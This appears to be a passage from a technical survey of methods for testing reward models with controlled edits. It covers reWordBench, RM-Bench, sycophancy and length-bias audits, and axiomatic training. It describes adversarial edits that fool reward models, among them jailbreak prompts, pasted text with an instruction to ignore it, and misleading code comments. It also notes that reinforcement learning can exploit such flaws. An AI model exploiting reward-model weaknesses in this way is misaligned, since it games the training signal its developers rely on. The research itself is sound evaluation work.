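*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses rankings, though for a different reason. Putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, so a slightly lower score might be fair. If both responses get quotation marks, their order should stay the same. Comparing rankings therefore allows for the change in style, but it can hide a fault. If quotation marks raised every score by five points, the ranking would not change and the reward model would pass, yet reinforcement learning could teach the language model to put quotation marks around everything. For edits to responses, checking both the ranking and the raw change in score is safer.

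The offset also causes trouble when developers combine several reward models, as *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 3. Taking the lower score for each response gives A 0 and B 1, so B wins. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its preferences, but A now wins by 2 to 1. The paper's remedy is an extra term in the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This gives the models a common offset, but it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

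In practice, the offsets may still carry information. For each of six reward models, *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. Human annotators had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with an expected 2.83 for a random selection. *Poolwise* then subtracted from each score the model's mean score on other responses to the same prompt, which removes b(x) and preserves every ranking within a prompt. The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, and by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three trained on pairs.

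So these models had learned something useful about how responses to different prompts compare, although their training loss did not require it. Relying on this would be risky because, for five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the data kept 46% to 60% of those in another dataset.

Developers can determine the offsets by training on different data. A model trained to predict ratings has to match the level of the ratings for each prompt as well as the differences between them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require the two responses in a pair to answer the same prompt. With enough comparisons between responses to different prompts, only one constant for the whole model would remain undetermined.

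### Scales and tolerances

Whether scores satisfy a constraint on diminishing gain depends on their scale. Rewards of 1, 2 and 2.9 rise by 1 and then by 0.9, so the gains shrink. Their exponentials are about 2.7, 7.4 and 18.2, which rise by 4.7 and then by 10.8. The ranking is the same on both scales, so best-of-n sampling would make the same choices. Both scales occur in the theory. Sun and colleagues write the Bradley–Terry probability as exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) and call exp(r) the utility.

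Reinforcement learning does distinguish between the scales because it maximises an average. Suppose a language model can either always write the middle response or alternate at random between the worst and the best. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the middle response is better on the first scale, where it scores 2 and the gamble averages 1.95. On the exponential scale, the gamble is better, averaging about 10.4 against 7.4. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use such gambles to define when one gain is larger than another. In the classical utility theory they start from, preferences between gambles fix the scores except for an added constant and a positive multiplier.

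Bradley–Terry training sets the reward scale with probabilities instead of gambles. A step of 1 in reward from the first response to the second means 73% of annotators would prefer the second, and a step of 0.9 from the second to the third means 71% would prefer the third. The steps therefore measure how much annotators agree, which can differ from how much the response improves. Nearly everyone prefers a response with a typo corrected, so the correction can produce a large step, while a more important improvement that annotators disagree about produces a small one. If a test finds that gains don't diminish, the result may reflect how much annotators agree rather than how much the responses improve.

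Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, describe how reward gaps between good responses affect training. Suppose one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but the gap in reward is 2.3 points. With β = 1, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by about ten. The paper proposes training on log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)) instead, where y_ref is the reference answer. This reduces the factor to about 1.01, and subtracting the reference score removes the prompt-dependent term b(x). A constraint of diminishing gain makes more sense on this scale, at least for responses already better than the reference.

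The Bradley–Terry formula also converts a tolerance into a preference probability. A gap of 0.2 between a response and its edited version corresponds to a 55% preference, which is close to indifference. But ten edits that each add 0.2 raise the reward by 2, which corresponds to an 88% preference, and a model trained with reinforcement learning may learn to make all ten. Tolerances for edits that a language model can repeat should therefore be very small, or the tester should apply the edit many times and limit the total change in reward.

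This reading assumes that the model's probabilities match people's choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that uses that need reliable probabilities require further calibration. The predicted probabilities can be too far from 50% or too close to it, so a tester should compare them with real choices before translating 0.2 into 55%. The translation doesn't apply to a model trained to predict ratings.

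Near certainty, small differences in probability can also correspond to large differences in reward. In an example from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024), two models learn that response 1 beats response 3 with probabilities of 99.99% and 98.01%, both within about one percentage point of the 99% in the training data. The first model's reward margin for response 1 over response 3 is more than five points larger than the second's. Both models give response 3 a 2% chance of beating response 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, response 1 then has a 99.5% chance of beating response 2 in the first model and a 50% chance in the second.

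A tester can avoid depending on the reward scale by using percentiles. The calibrated reward in *InfAlign* (2024) is, in effect, the share of a language model's own responses to the prompt that score no higher than the response in question. Neither b(x) nor any increasing transformation of the scores changes it. A constraint might then require that a harmless edit move a response by at most five percentile points. However, this constraint can miss reward increases at the top of the range, where reinforcement learning pushes responses. A response that already outscores every sample stays at 100% however much padding raises its reward.

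| Constraint | Does adding b(x) leave the result unchanged? | Does any increasing transformation? |
|---|---|---|
| One response must outscore another, same prompt | yes | yes |
| Two scores within ε, same prompt | yes | no |
| Diminishing gain, same prompt | yes | no |
| Raw scores within ε under two prompts | no | no |
| Gaps within ε under two prompts | yes | no |
| Same ranking under two prompts | yes | yes |

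### Constraints that hold by construction

A reward model that scores each response alone cannot be intransitive. Its scores are numbers, so if y₁ scores higher than y₂ and y₂ higher than y₃, then y₁ scores higher than y₃. The order of two responses also cannot affect the result, because the model scores them separately. Testing either property therefore cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one, since even assigning each response a fixed random score would produce a perfect satisfaction rate.

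The Bradley–Terry formula adds a stricter rule that also holds automatically. If y₁ beats y₂ 73% of the time and y₂ beats y₃ 73% of the time, the two score gaps of one point add up to two, so y₁ must beat y₃ 88% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity and dependence on a single score among the assumptions that real preferences often violate. One annotator might prefer A to B because it is shorter, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it is friendlier. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, so a reward model trained on these choices will still be transitive but will get at least one of the pairs wrong. The tester has to look at the annotators' choices to find such errors.

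These guarantees require the model to give the same input the same score every time. A language model that writes out a rating may not. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked two Claude models for ten ratings of each response and used the average. Even then, the models gave tied scores to 27% and 36% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. These ties would violate a constraint that requires one response to score strictly higher, so the tester should report ties separately from reversals.

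A judge that compares two responses directly has no such guarantees, so checking its consistency can reveal errors. Ribeiro and colleagues found both kinds of failure in BERT and RoBERTa, language models trained to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. Both were about 91% accurate, but swapping the questions changed BERT's answer in 4.4% of cases and RoBERTa's in 2.2%. The models also broke rules such as "if a matches b and a matches c, then b matches c" in 9.7% and 8.5% of cases, respectively. A judge of responses can fail in the same ways, for instance by favouring whichever response comes first.

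A developer can remove the effect of response order by running the judge twice, once in each order, and averaging P(y₁, y₂) with 1 − P(y₂, y₁). The averaged preferences may still be intransitive. Averaging also hides the judge's sensitivity to order, so the tester should measure that sensitivity first.

### Three hard cases

Ludwick and Hsiao check three conditions before they accept a test case. The constraint must suit the judge's purpose, the edited text must contain the intended change, and the required result must apply to that text. Their system proposed 133 constraints for judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity, and 81% met the first condition. Of the texts written for these constraints, 71% contained the intended change, and the required result applied to 99% of those. Therefore, 57% of potential cases met all three conditions. GPT-5.2 decided whether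 each condition was met, so the true share may differ. A rival system used the same seven edits for all five judges, and 10 of the 35 combinations were unsuitable.

The padding constraint covers only added sentences that don't help the user. Suppose a user asks how to delete a folder from the Linux command line, and the response gives the right command. Adding "This permanently deletes everything inside, so check the folder's name first" should raise the score, but adding a sentence of similar length, such as "Linux has many useful commands for managing folders," should not. A test that treated every added sentence as padding would penalize a reward model for giving the response a higher score when it includes the warning.

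The required result can also depend on the scorer. Ludwick and Hsiao note that adding relevant detail should lower a concision score but raise a coverage score if the detail was missing. A general reward model has to weigh concision against coverage. The safest tests for it use sentences that would be empty in any response and caveats that almost every reader would want. Sensible people disagree about many sentences between these extremes, and no constraint should cover them.

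Zheng and colleagues illustrate invariance by changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". A model that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative should give both the same label. A reward model may need to score them differently because the change alters the tone. "Excellent" may be worse if the prompt asks for a restrained review and better if it asks for an enthusiastic one. "Please submit the form again" and "You got the form wrong, so do it again" also differ in tone. Both lead to the same action, but a customer would reasonably prefer the first.

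An invariance constraint on paraphrases needs a precondition that covers tone and strength of claim as well as meaning. Wu and colleagues paraphrase both responses and compare the rankings, which helps only if both responses change in tone by about the same amount. If the tester changes the tone on purpose, the prompt has to specify which tone is right.

The prompt is "What is 17 × 24? Reply with the number only." Response A is "408", response B is "The answer is 408", and response C is "418". A should outscore B because it follows the instruction, and it should outscore C because it is correct. Neither constraint determines whether B, a correct answer in the wrong format, should outscore C, a wrong answer in the right format. A person would prefer B. A program that accepts only a bare number would reject B and accept C, although a wrong number that goes unnoticed may do more damage than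 an error message. Unless the prompt explains how the answer will be used, a tester should leave out the comparison between B and C.

The constraint is simpler if the prompt requests no format. Wu and colleagues noticed that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct response gives its final answer in a box and every incorrect one gives it under a heading. A model could therefore identify the correct response from the box alone. The tester can swap the two formats and require the correct response to still score higher.

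## Testing reward models with controlled changes to text

Wu and colleagues tried this format swap on ten reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 ranked 95% of the mathematics pairs correctly before the swap and 73% after it, so it had relied partly on the box. InternLM2-20B went from 94% to 95%. The two models' scores on the original pairs were too similar to show this difference.

### Twenty-eight ways to change a test pair

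The swap belongs to reWordBench, a set of 28 changes to the prompts and responses of RewardBench:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Controlled (9) | add quotation marks; add spaces around punctuation; append a random Twitter handle; append a random web address; append empty phrases such as "and true is true"; paste the better response before the prompt, or after it, with an instruction to ignore it; encode the prompt by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, or 2 places |
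| Naturalistic (10) | paraphrase; translate into Spanish and back; convert to speech and back; use look-alike characters from other alphabets; swap neighbouring letters; replace letters at random; replace letters with their neighbours on the keyboard; insert letters; delete letters; delete a word |
| Aimed at one subject (9) | shorten the names and spacing in code; add the comment "bad" to every line of both programs; add "bad" to the correct program and "good" to the wrong one; append the other response's code; swap the mathematics formats; put the request inside one of four jailbreak prompts |

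The controlled changes use fixed templates that preserve the meaning by design. The naturalistic changes imitate typing errors, speech recognition and scanned text, and they preserve the meaning only roughly. Several changes in the last group preserve only the ranking of the two responses. For example, shortening every variable name to one letter makes both programs harder to read, but the correct program is still better. A jailbreak prompt, which is meant to make a language model break its safety rules, changes what the user asks for, but the reward model must still score the refusal above the harmful answer to pass the test.

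Wu and colleagues measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between the original pairs and the changed ones. They took their ten models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven score each response separately, and three are generative models that name the better of two. Some of the largest drops were these:

| Change | Reward model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
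| "Bad" on correct code, "good" on wrong code | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% |
| Jailbreak prompt with an amoral character | Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 91% | 8% |
| Other response's code appended | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93% | 15% |
| Prompt encoded, letters shifted 2 places | GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 19% |
| Better response pasted before the prompt | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 87% | 44% |
| Look-alike characters | GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% | 51% |
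| Paraphrase | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91% | 75% |

The code comments give the clearest evidence of a fault. Comments have no effect on what a program does, so labeling a wrong line "good" doesn't correct it, yet all ten models lost at least 35 points on this change. The jailbreak results vary far more. The prompt that sharply lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter evaluator raised that of Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B from 91% to 96%.

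The cipher results are harder to interpret because a drop may come from the reward model's inability to decode the prompt rather than from a bias. The printed instructions for the 2-place shift also mistakenly describe a shift of 13 places.

The drop in accuracy can understate how often a reward model violates the formal constraint. The constraint requires each pair to keep its order, but reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the average, so accuracy can stay the same despite many violations. Appending "and true is true" and similar phrases raised the accuracy of QRM-Llama3.1-8B from 71% to 83%, so at least 12% of its pairs must have changed order, and each of those changes violates the constraint. Wu and colleagues also found that some changes with little effect on accuracy greatly altered the raw rewards.

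After small-scale manual checks, Wu and colleagues describe the machine-made versions of the texts as reasonable, but they give no error rate. For three of the changes (translation, speech and deleted words), a program also discarded any text whose automatic similarity to the original fell below 0.7. This filter still lets errors through. In one of the paper's examples, conversion to speech and back turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", and the "sharks" in the other response into "sharps". Some of these test cases may therefore be faulty, like some of Ludwick and Hsiao's generated texts, and this could account for part of the drop on the naturalistic changes. The templates and the code comments don't have this problem.

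### A penalty on differences between paraphrases

To repair the fault, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Their training data, HelpSteer2, contains ratings instead of pairs. For a response y with rating s and a paraphrase y′, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

with α = 10. Suppose a response has a rating of 3, and the model scores it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.7. The first term is only 0.04, but the second is 2.5, so training mostly works on closing the gap. The first term keeps the model from simply giving every response the same score.

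They compared this model with one that had no paraphrases and with another that treated the paraphrases as extra training examples. Each cell gives accuracy on the original pairs and then on the changed ones:

| RewardBench group | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
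| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty made the accuracy drop smaller in all four groups and gave the best accuracy on changed text in three of them. It also lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 2 to 6 points. On Safety, the penalised model was less accurate both before and after the changes, so its smaller drop there is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues point out that HelpSteer2 has no examples written for safety.

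The penalty targets paraphrasing, but it did not always reduce the drop that paraphrasing causes. That drop fell from 5.0 points to 1.4 on Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on Safety. On Chat Hard it barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4, although the average drop from all the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. On Reasoning, the drop from paraphrasing rose slightly. The penalty may partly make scores less sensitive to wording in general, without teaching the model which texts mean the same thing. That would also explain the lost accuracy, since a subtle error is often a small difference in wording.

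The penalised model also chose better responses, according to Llama-3-70B, which had also written the training paraphrases. In best-of-64 sampling, and in fine-tuning on responses selected that way, the penalised model's outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with those of the standard reward model. When Wu and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, the penalised model won 52% to 58%. No people compared the outputs.

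### Small errors in attractive responses

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models detect errors, which invariance tests don't measure. It uses pairs of responses in which one is correct and the other contains an error. In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation false but lowered the score by only 0.01. A longer version of the false explanation scored higher than the correct one, at 4.66.

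GPT-4o wrote most of the responses. For chat questions, it inserted factual errors into correct answers, and annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers and used known solutions or automatic tests to pick a right one and a wrong one. They produced each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each style of the right response with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In "easy" comparisons the right response has the richer style, in "normal" ones the styles match, and in "hard" ones the wrong response has the richer style.

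| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | 86.9% | 66.7% | 37.7% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The first model had the best average of nearly 40 models, but it was right on only 28.4% of hard mathematics pairs. A scorer based only on style would get 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard ones. The gap between the easy and hard columns therefore measures the influence of style, and the middle column measures how well the model detects errors. SOLAR has the best hard score in the table because it favors plain responses over elaborate ones. Ranking models by hard accuracy alone would reward that bias.

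These results are for models from 2024, but the benchmark's hard part is still in use. *BiasReducer* (2026), for instance, uses it alongside JudgeBiasBench, a newer benchmark that covers authority, assertiveness, flattery and other superficial qualities.

### Asking people about the same pairs

Everyone can agree that a response with a factual error should lose, but a tester may be wrong about whether readers want lists or technical vocabulary. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used human judgments to find out what readers prefer on five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model first rewrote a response to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The test compares these two rewrites so that both texts carry the same traces of machine writing. Each feature had 100 pairs, and three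 people judged each pair.

Four reward models and three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then chose between the same rewrites. The reward models were all trained on the same Skywork preference data. Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

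Models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. If a constraint had said that adding a list must not raise the score, the models would have violated it in nearly nine cases out of ten, and most of those violations would have been false alarms. Câmara and Hauff ran the same kind of check when they compared ranking constraints with relevance labels.

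In tests of agreement with the user, the reward models preferred the flattering version at close to people's overall rate of about 50%. The judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

The disagreement rates are probably somewhat too high, because the comparison counts any difference in a model's scores, however small, as a preference. People could call a tie, and a pair without a majority for the strengthened version counts as a vote against it. Reward models hardly ever give exact ties. If people see no difference between the texts in a set of pairs, and a model scores the texts in each pair 2.00 and 2.01 in random order, the model is still counted as disagreeing with people on about half of the pairs.

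The bias may come partly from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference that can't justify the models' strong one. On the test pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people.

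### Newer models overcorrect for length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five newer reward models still had these faults. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. For comparison, they also tested an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The length test used grade-school mathematics problems, each with a correct solution of about 170 words and a wrong one of about 180. A language model then expanded the correct solution to about 480 words. A reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one as often in its long version as in its short one.

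A second test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some of the answers. Here Fein and colleagues state the required order as a formula. With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for the expression of uncertainty:

r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

The formula applies to reward models that can do the task. A third test added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt, and used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion.

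| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Hesitant correct answer beats confident wrong one | Picks the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.0% | 63% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.9% | 43% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 55.6% | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 56.8% | 58% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 46.3% | 31% |

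The older model has the familiar bias toward long responses. It can't tell right solutions from wrong ones of equal length, but it picks the right one 84% of the time when the right one is longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and the accuracy of AllenAI's drops 25 points when the correct solution gets longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and apparently overcorrected. Some of the drop may instead come from mistakes in the long versions, since the model that wrote them has only 8 billion parameters.

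The padding constraint only forbids padding from raising a response's score, so a lower score does not violate it. The fault is that the model penalizes length more than a wrong answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a related 2025 result in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

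Many length tests would miss this reversal. The test in *BiasReducer* contains 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the longer response is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much Markdown. A scorer that always picked the shorter text would therefore get a perfect result. A length test also needs pairs in which the longer response is the right choice.

The third numerical column comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Three of the five models score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one more often than the reverse. The last link of the formula, which puts a hesitant wrong answer above a confident wrong one, fails more often. Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, one of the strongest public reward models, scored the hesitant answer higher in only 2.4% of the MMLU cases and 0.7% of the mathematics cases. A scorer with no preference between the two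 would do so half the time. In this comparison, the model behaves like scorer B from the invented example of two crude scorers.

The nearly unanimous preference for the confident wrong answer can't be defended on the grounds that a grader of exam answers has no reason to care about tone. That would support equal scores for the two wrong answers, which the formula allows.

The ideal figure in the last column is zero. Even the best model switched to the user's wrong answer on about a quarter of the questions it had previously got right. Correct suggestions could also lower accuracy. When the user proposed the right answer, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B chose it only 89% of the time, compared with 100% without the suggestion.

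### Average losses and deliberate attacks

Counting reversals misses cases where a model still ranks the better response first but with less confidence. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response is preferred. A model passes if a change to the text lowers the average probability by no more than a margin the user sets. A permutation test then checks whether the drop could be due to chance. It randomly flips the signs of the drops for individual pairs many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed one. Because each model is tested on ten changes, a further correction limits false alarms.

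The ten changes include typing errors and stray web addresses in the prompt, and synonyms, extra length, Markdown and translation in the responses. Zang and colleagues used them to test 26 reward models on RM-Bench. In the paper's table for chat questions, 22 models show a significant loss under at least one change, though the number of failures given in the text is 21. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is one of the 22, with losses of 0.45 for synonyms and 0.55 for translation.

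Each of those two figures is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses, so a tiny loss can look large if it is nearly the same for every pair. If P fell by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the figure would be 1.0, although hardly any choices would change.

The precondition is also in doubt for the two changes that did the most harm. Zang and colleagues first describe the changed responses as "semantically equivalent", but later write that synonyms and translation "alter the semantic core". If a synonym changes the meaning, a change in confidence may be right. If the user writes in English and both responses are translated into another language, both are poor, and a reasonable scorer might show a weaker preference between them.

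Changing both responses in the same way can also hide a bias, as in the quotation mark example. The model tulu-2-dpo-13b showed no significant loss in this audit, even when both responses were made longer or given Markdown. But in RM-Bench, its accuracy fell from 87% to 38% when the richer style moved from the right response to the wrong one. An audit therefore needs to test pairs that differ in style as well as pairs changed in the same way.

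*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for the worst case instead of the average. Its definition resembles an IR constraint in requiring that if people prefer the same response before and after a change, the reward model must too. One method finds the words to which the score is most sensitive and repeatedly asks GPT-4o to rephrase them until the model's preference flips. Another appends a warning to the better response and praise to the worse one. The paper lists an accuracy of 0% on the changed pairs because it kept only the pairs that had flipped. The result proves that such texts exist for two Skywork-V2 models but does not measure how common they are.

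A search of this kind also tends to find cases that the precondition handles poorly. In the paper's example, a user describes drinking to feel better. The better response begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", and the rewrite begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". Both give the same advice, but the rewrite's tone is flippant, and a reader might well rate it lower for that.

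### Order and wording in the prompt

A tester can check whether a judge favours whichever response comes first by swapping the responses and counting how often the verdict changes. Accuracy can't replace this count, because a judge that is 80% accurate in each order may change its verdict on anywhere from none to 40% of the pairs, depending on how many of its errors fall on the same pairs both times.

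The audits above mostly test other changes, and the closest result concerns the order of options inside a prompt. Fein and colleagues listed four answers in the question and moved the correct one from first place to last. Reward models that score each response separately can still fail this test, because the prompt is part of their input. For Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, the move changed accuracy by 24 points on the mathematics problems, by 2 on MMLU, and not at all on BigBench. The four newer models tended to favour the first position and DeBERTa the last. The constraint that option order should not matter is hard to dispute here, since neither the question nor the response changes.

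The wording of an instruction also affects verdicts. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (September 2026) tests models that judge whether a robot has completed a task. Its paraphrases replace words, restructure sentences, or shift between describing the action and describing the goal. For GPT-5.1, the paper's measure of instability rose from 0.153 to 0.204 to 0.300 across these three kinds. With the third kind, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout changed between "success" and "failure" on more than half of the robot's runs. Models trained specifically as reward models were much more stable. Raw verdicts can be compared fairly here because "success" has a fixed meaning, unlike a Bradley–Terry score.

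The general-purpose judges in these audits are a generation or more behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact rates reported for them may be out of date. The evidence on reward models with public weights is more recent, and the best of these models still fail tests of length, hedging, agreement and option order.

### How formal the tests are

| Audit | Precondition | Required relation |
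|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | the change preserves the meaning, or at least the ranking | same order before and after |
| Liu and colleagues | one response is correct and the other has an error, in any style | the correct one scores higher (implied by the accuracy measure) |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | the two responses differ mainly in one feature | none fixed in advance; the human majority decides |
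| Fein and colleagues, hedging test | same question, with correct and incorrect answers, hedged or direct | the four-part order |
| Zang and colleagues | a named change to a whole dataset | average preference probability falls by at most m |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | people's preference is the same before and after | same order before and after |
| *BiasReducer*, length test | one response is at least 1.3 times as long, and people prefer the other | the preferred one scores higher (implied) |

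Most of these audits thus contain something close to a constraint, though only some write it as a formula. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) is one of the exceptions, because it only defines biases as quantities that a program can count, such as characters or paragraph breaks. These counts are enough to measure a correlation with the score, but the definition doesn't specify when a longer response deserves a higher score.

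The resemblance to information retrieval seems mostly accidental. Liu, Bharadwaj, Wu and their respective colleagues do not cite Fang and colleagues, and neither does *Preference Instability in Reward Models*. Wu and colleagues come closest, citing a 2022 study by Penha, Câmara and Hauff on how search systems handle reworded queries.

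## Training reward models to satisfy constraints

A test case for a constraint is two texts and the order their scores should have. Reward models learn from pairs of the same form, so a developer who finds a violation can generate more cases of that kind and train on them. Corby Rosset, a researcher at Microsoft, tried this with two groups of colleagues, first on a neural ranker and then on a reward model. The papers on both projects cite Fang and colleagues' constraints as a precedent.

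### Ranking constraints as an extra loss

Rosset, Mitra and colleagues (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Regularizing Neural Ranking Models*, trained a ranker on MS MARCO and made an edited copy of every training passage, using one of four rules chosen at random. Two rules insert a query word, and the copy must then score higher (TFC1 and TFC3). The other two delete every occurrence of a query word or insert random words, and the copy must score lower (TFC1 and LNC1). When the original d should beat its copy d′, the training loss grows by

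λ · max(0, μ − [f(d, q) − f(d′, q)])

This term is zero once the original scores higher by at least the margin μ, and λ sets the weight of the constraints relative to the human labels.

The extra loss helped most when labels were scarce. It raised MRR from 0.154 to 0.200 with 10,000 training queries, but only from 0.261 to 0.269 with the full training set. The padding constraint on its own lowered MRR to 0.115. Random words inserted into a passage look nothing like the padding on real web pages, and the ranker may have learned to penalize any word that seemed out of place. That shortcut fails once the training data also contains query words inserted at random positions, because the constraints require those words to raise the score. Rosset and colleagues did not report a run with every constraint except padding, so the padding pairs may have added nothing to the combined result. Padding can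 still help in training, however. The survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022) describes a ranker that improved after its developers added noisier copies of documents to the training data and gave them lower relevance values.

### Six axioms for long answers

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, applied the idea to answers several paragraphs long. They call their reward model a preference model and their constraints axioms. Most of the questions came from Stack Exchange, a group of forums where users vote on each other's answers, and ChatGPT wrote the additional answers.

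| Axiom | Answer that should win | Answer that should lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Usefulness | one with more upvotes | one with fewer upvotes |
| 1. Relevance | any answer to the question | an answer to a related question |
| 2. Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer with search results to draw on (open-book) | ChatGPT's answer without them (closed-book) |
| 3. Truthfulness | an open-book or closed-book answer | an open-book answer with falsified claims |
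| 4. Relevant grounding | ChatGPT's answer from relevant passages | ChatGPT's answer from irrelevant passages only |
| 5. Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the two most upvoted answers | an answer with fewer upvotes than either |

Axiom 0 is ordinary preference data, since nothing in the two texts determines which one has more votes. The other five axioms specify how to build each pair, and much of the work went into keeping the losing answer from being too easy to spot. For axiom 1, a program finds the ten most similar questions that are not paraphrases and samples their answers in proportion to upvotes. The losing answers are therefore often well written too, and the model has to check whether an answer fits the question. For axiom 3, ChatGPT splits an answer into separate claims, falsifies each one and rejoins them into fluent text. For axiom 5, ChatGPT combines two answers, but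 sometimes it just pastes them together. A program therefore measures what share of each answer's word sequences reappears in the combination, and discards combinations that copy nearly everything or nearly nothing.

The training loss for a pair is

max(0, m − [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])

where y⁺ is the intended winner and m is a margin. For forum answers, m is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their votes, so an answer with 100 votes should lead one with 10 votes by a full point. For pairs that involve ChatGPT's answers, m is 0.25. A lead of 0.1 then costs 0.15, and a lead of 0.3 costs nothing. The Bradley–Terry loss never quite reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the two scores apart even when the model already ranks the pair correctly.

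### Asking people about the axioms

Before training, Rosset and colleagues sampled pairs of each type and asked annotators to compare the two answers in each pair. They removed any type for which annotators preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time. They also asked GPT-4 to make the same comparisons.

| Axiom | Intended winner and loser | People prefer the winner | GPT-4 prefers the winner |
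|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | most upvoted answer, worst answer | 79.1% | 94.0% |
| 1 | most upvoted answer, answer to a related question | 73.9% | 93.1% |
| 2 | open-book, closed-book | 57.4% | 71.2% |
| 3 | open-book, falsified | 74.5% | 93.2% |
| 3 | most upvoted answer, falsified | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| 4 | relevant passages, irrelevant passages | 89.0% | 91.6% |
| 5 | combination, most upvoted answer | 80.3% | 77.5% |

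The cut removed the pair that defines axiom 2. ChatGPT could often answer without the search results, so the open-book answer was not reliably better. The axiom's remaining pairs were easier, such as an open-book answer against a poor forum answer. Every type of pair would have passed if GPT-4 alone had done the checking.

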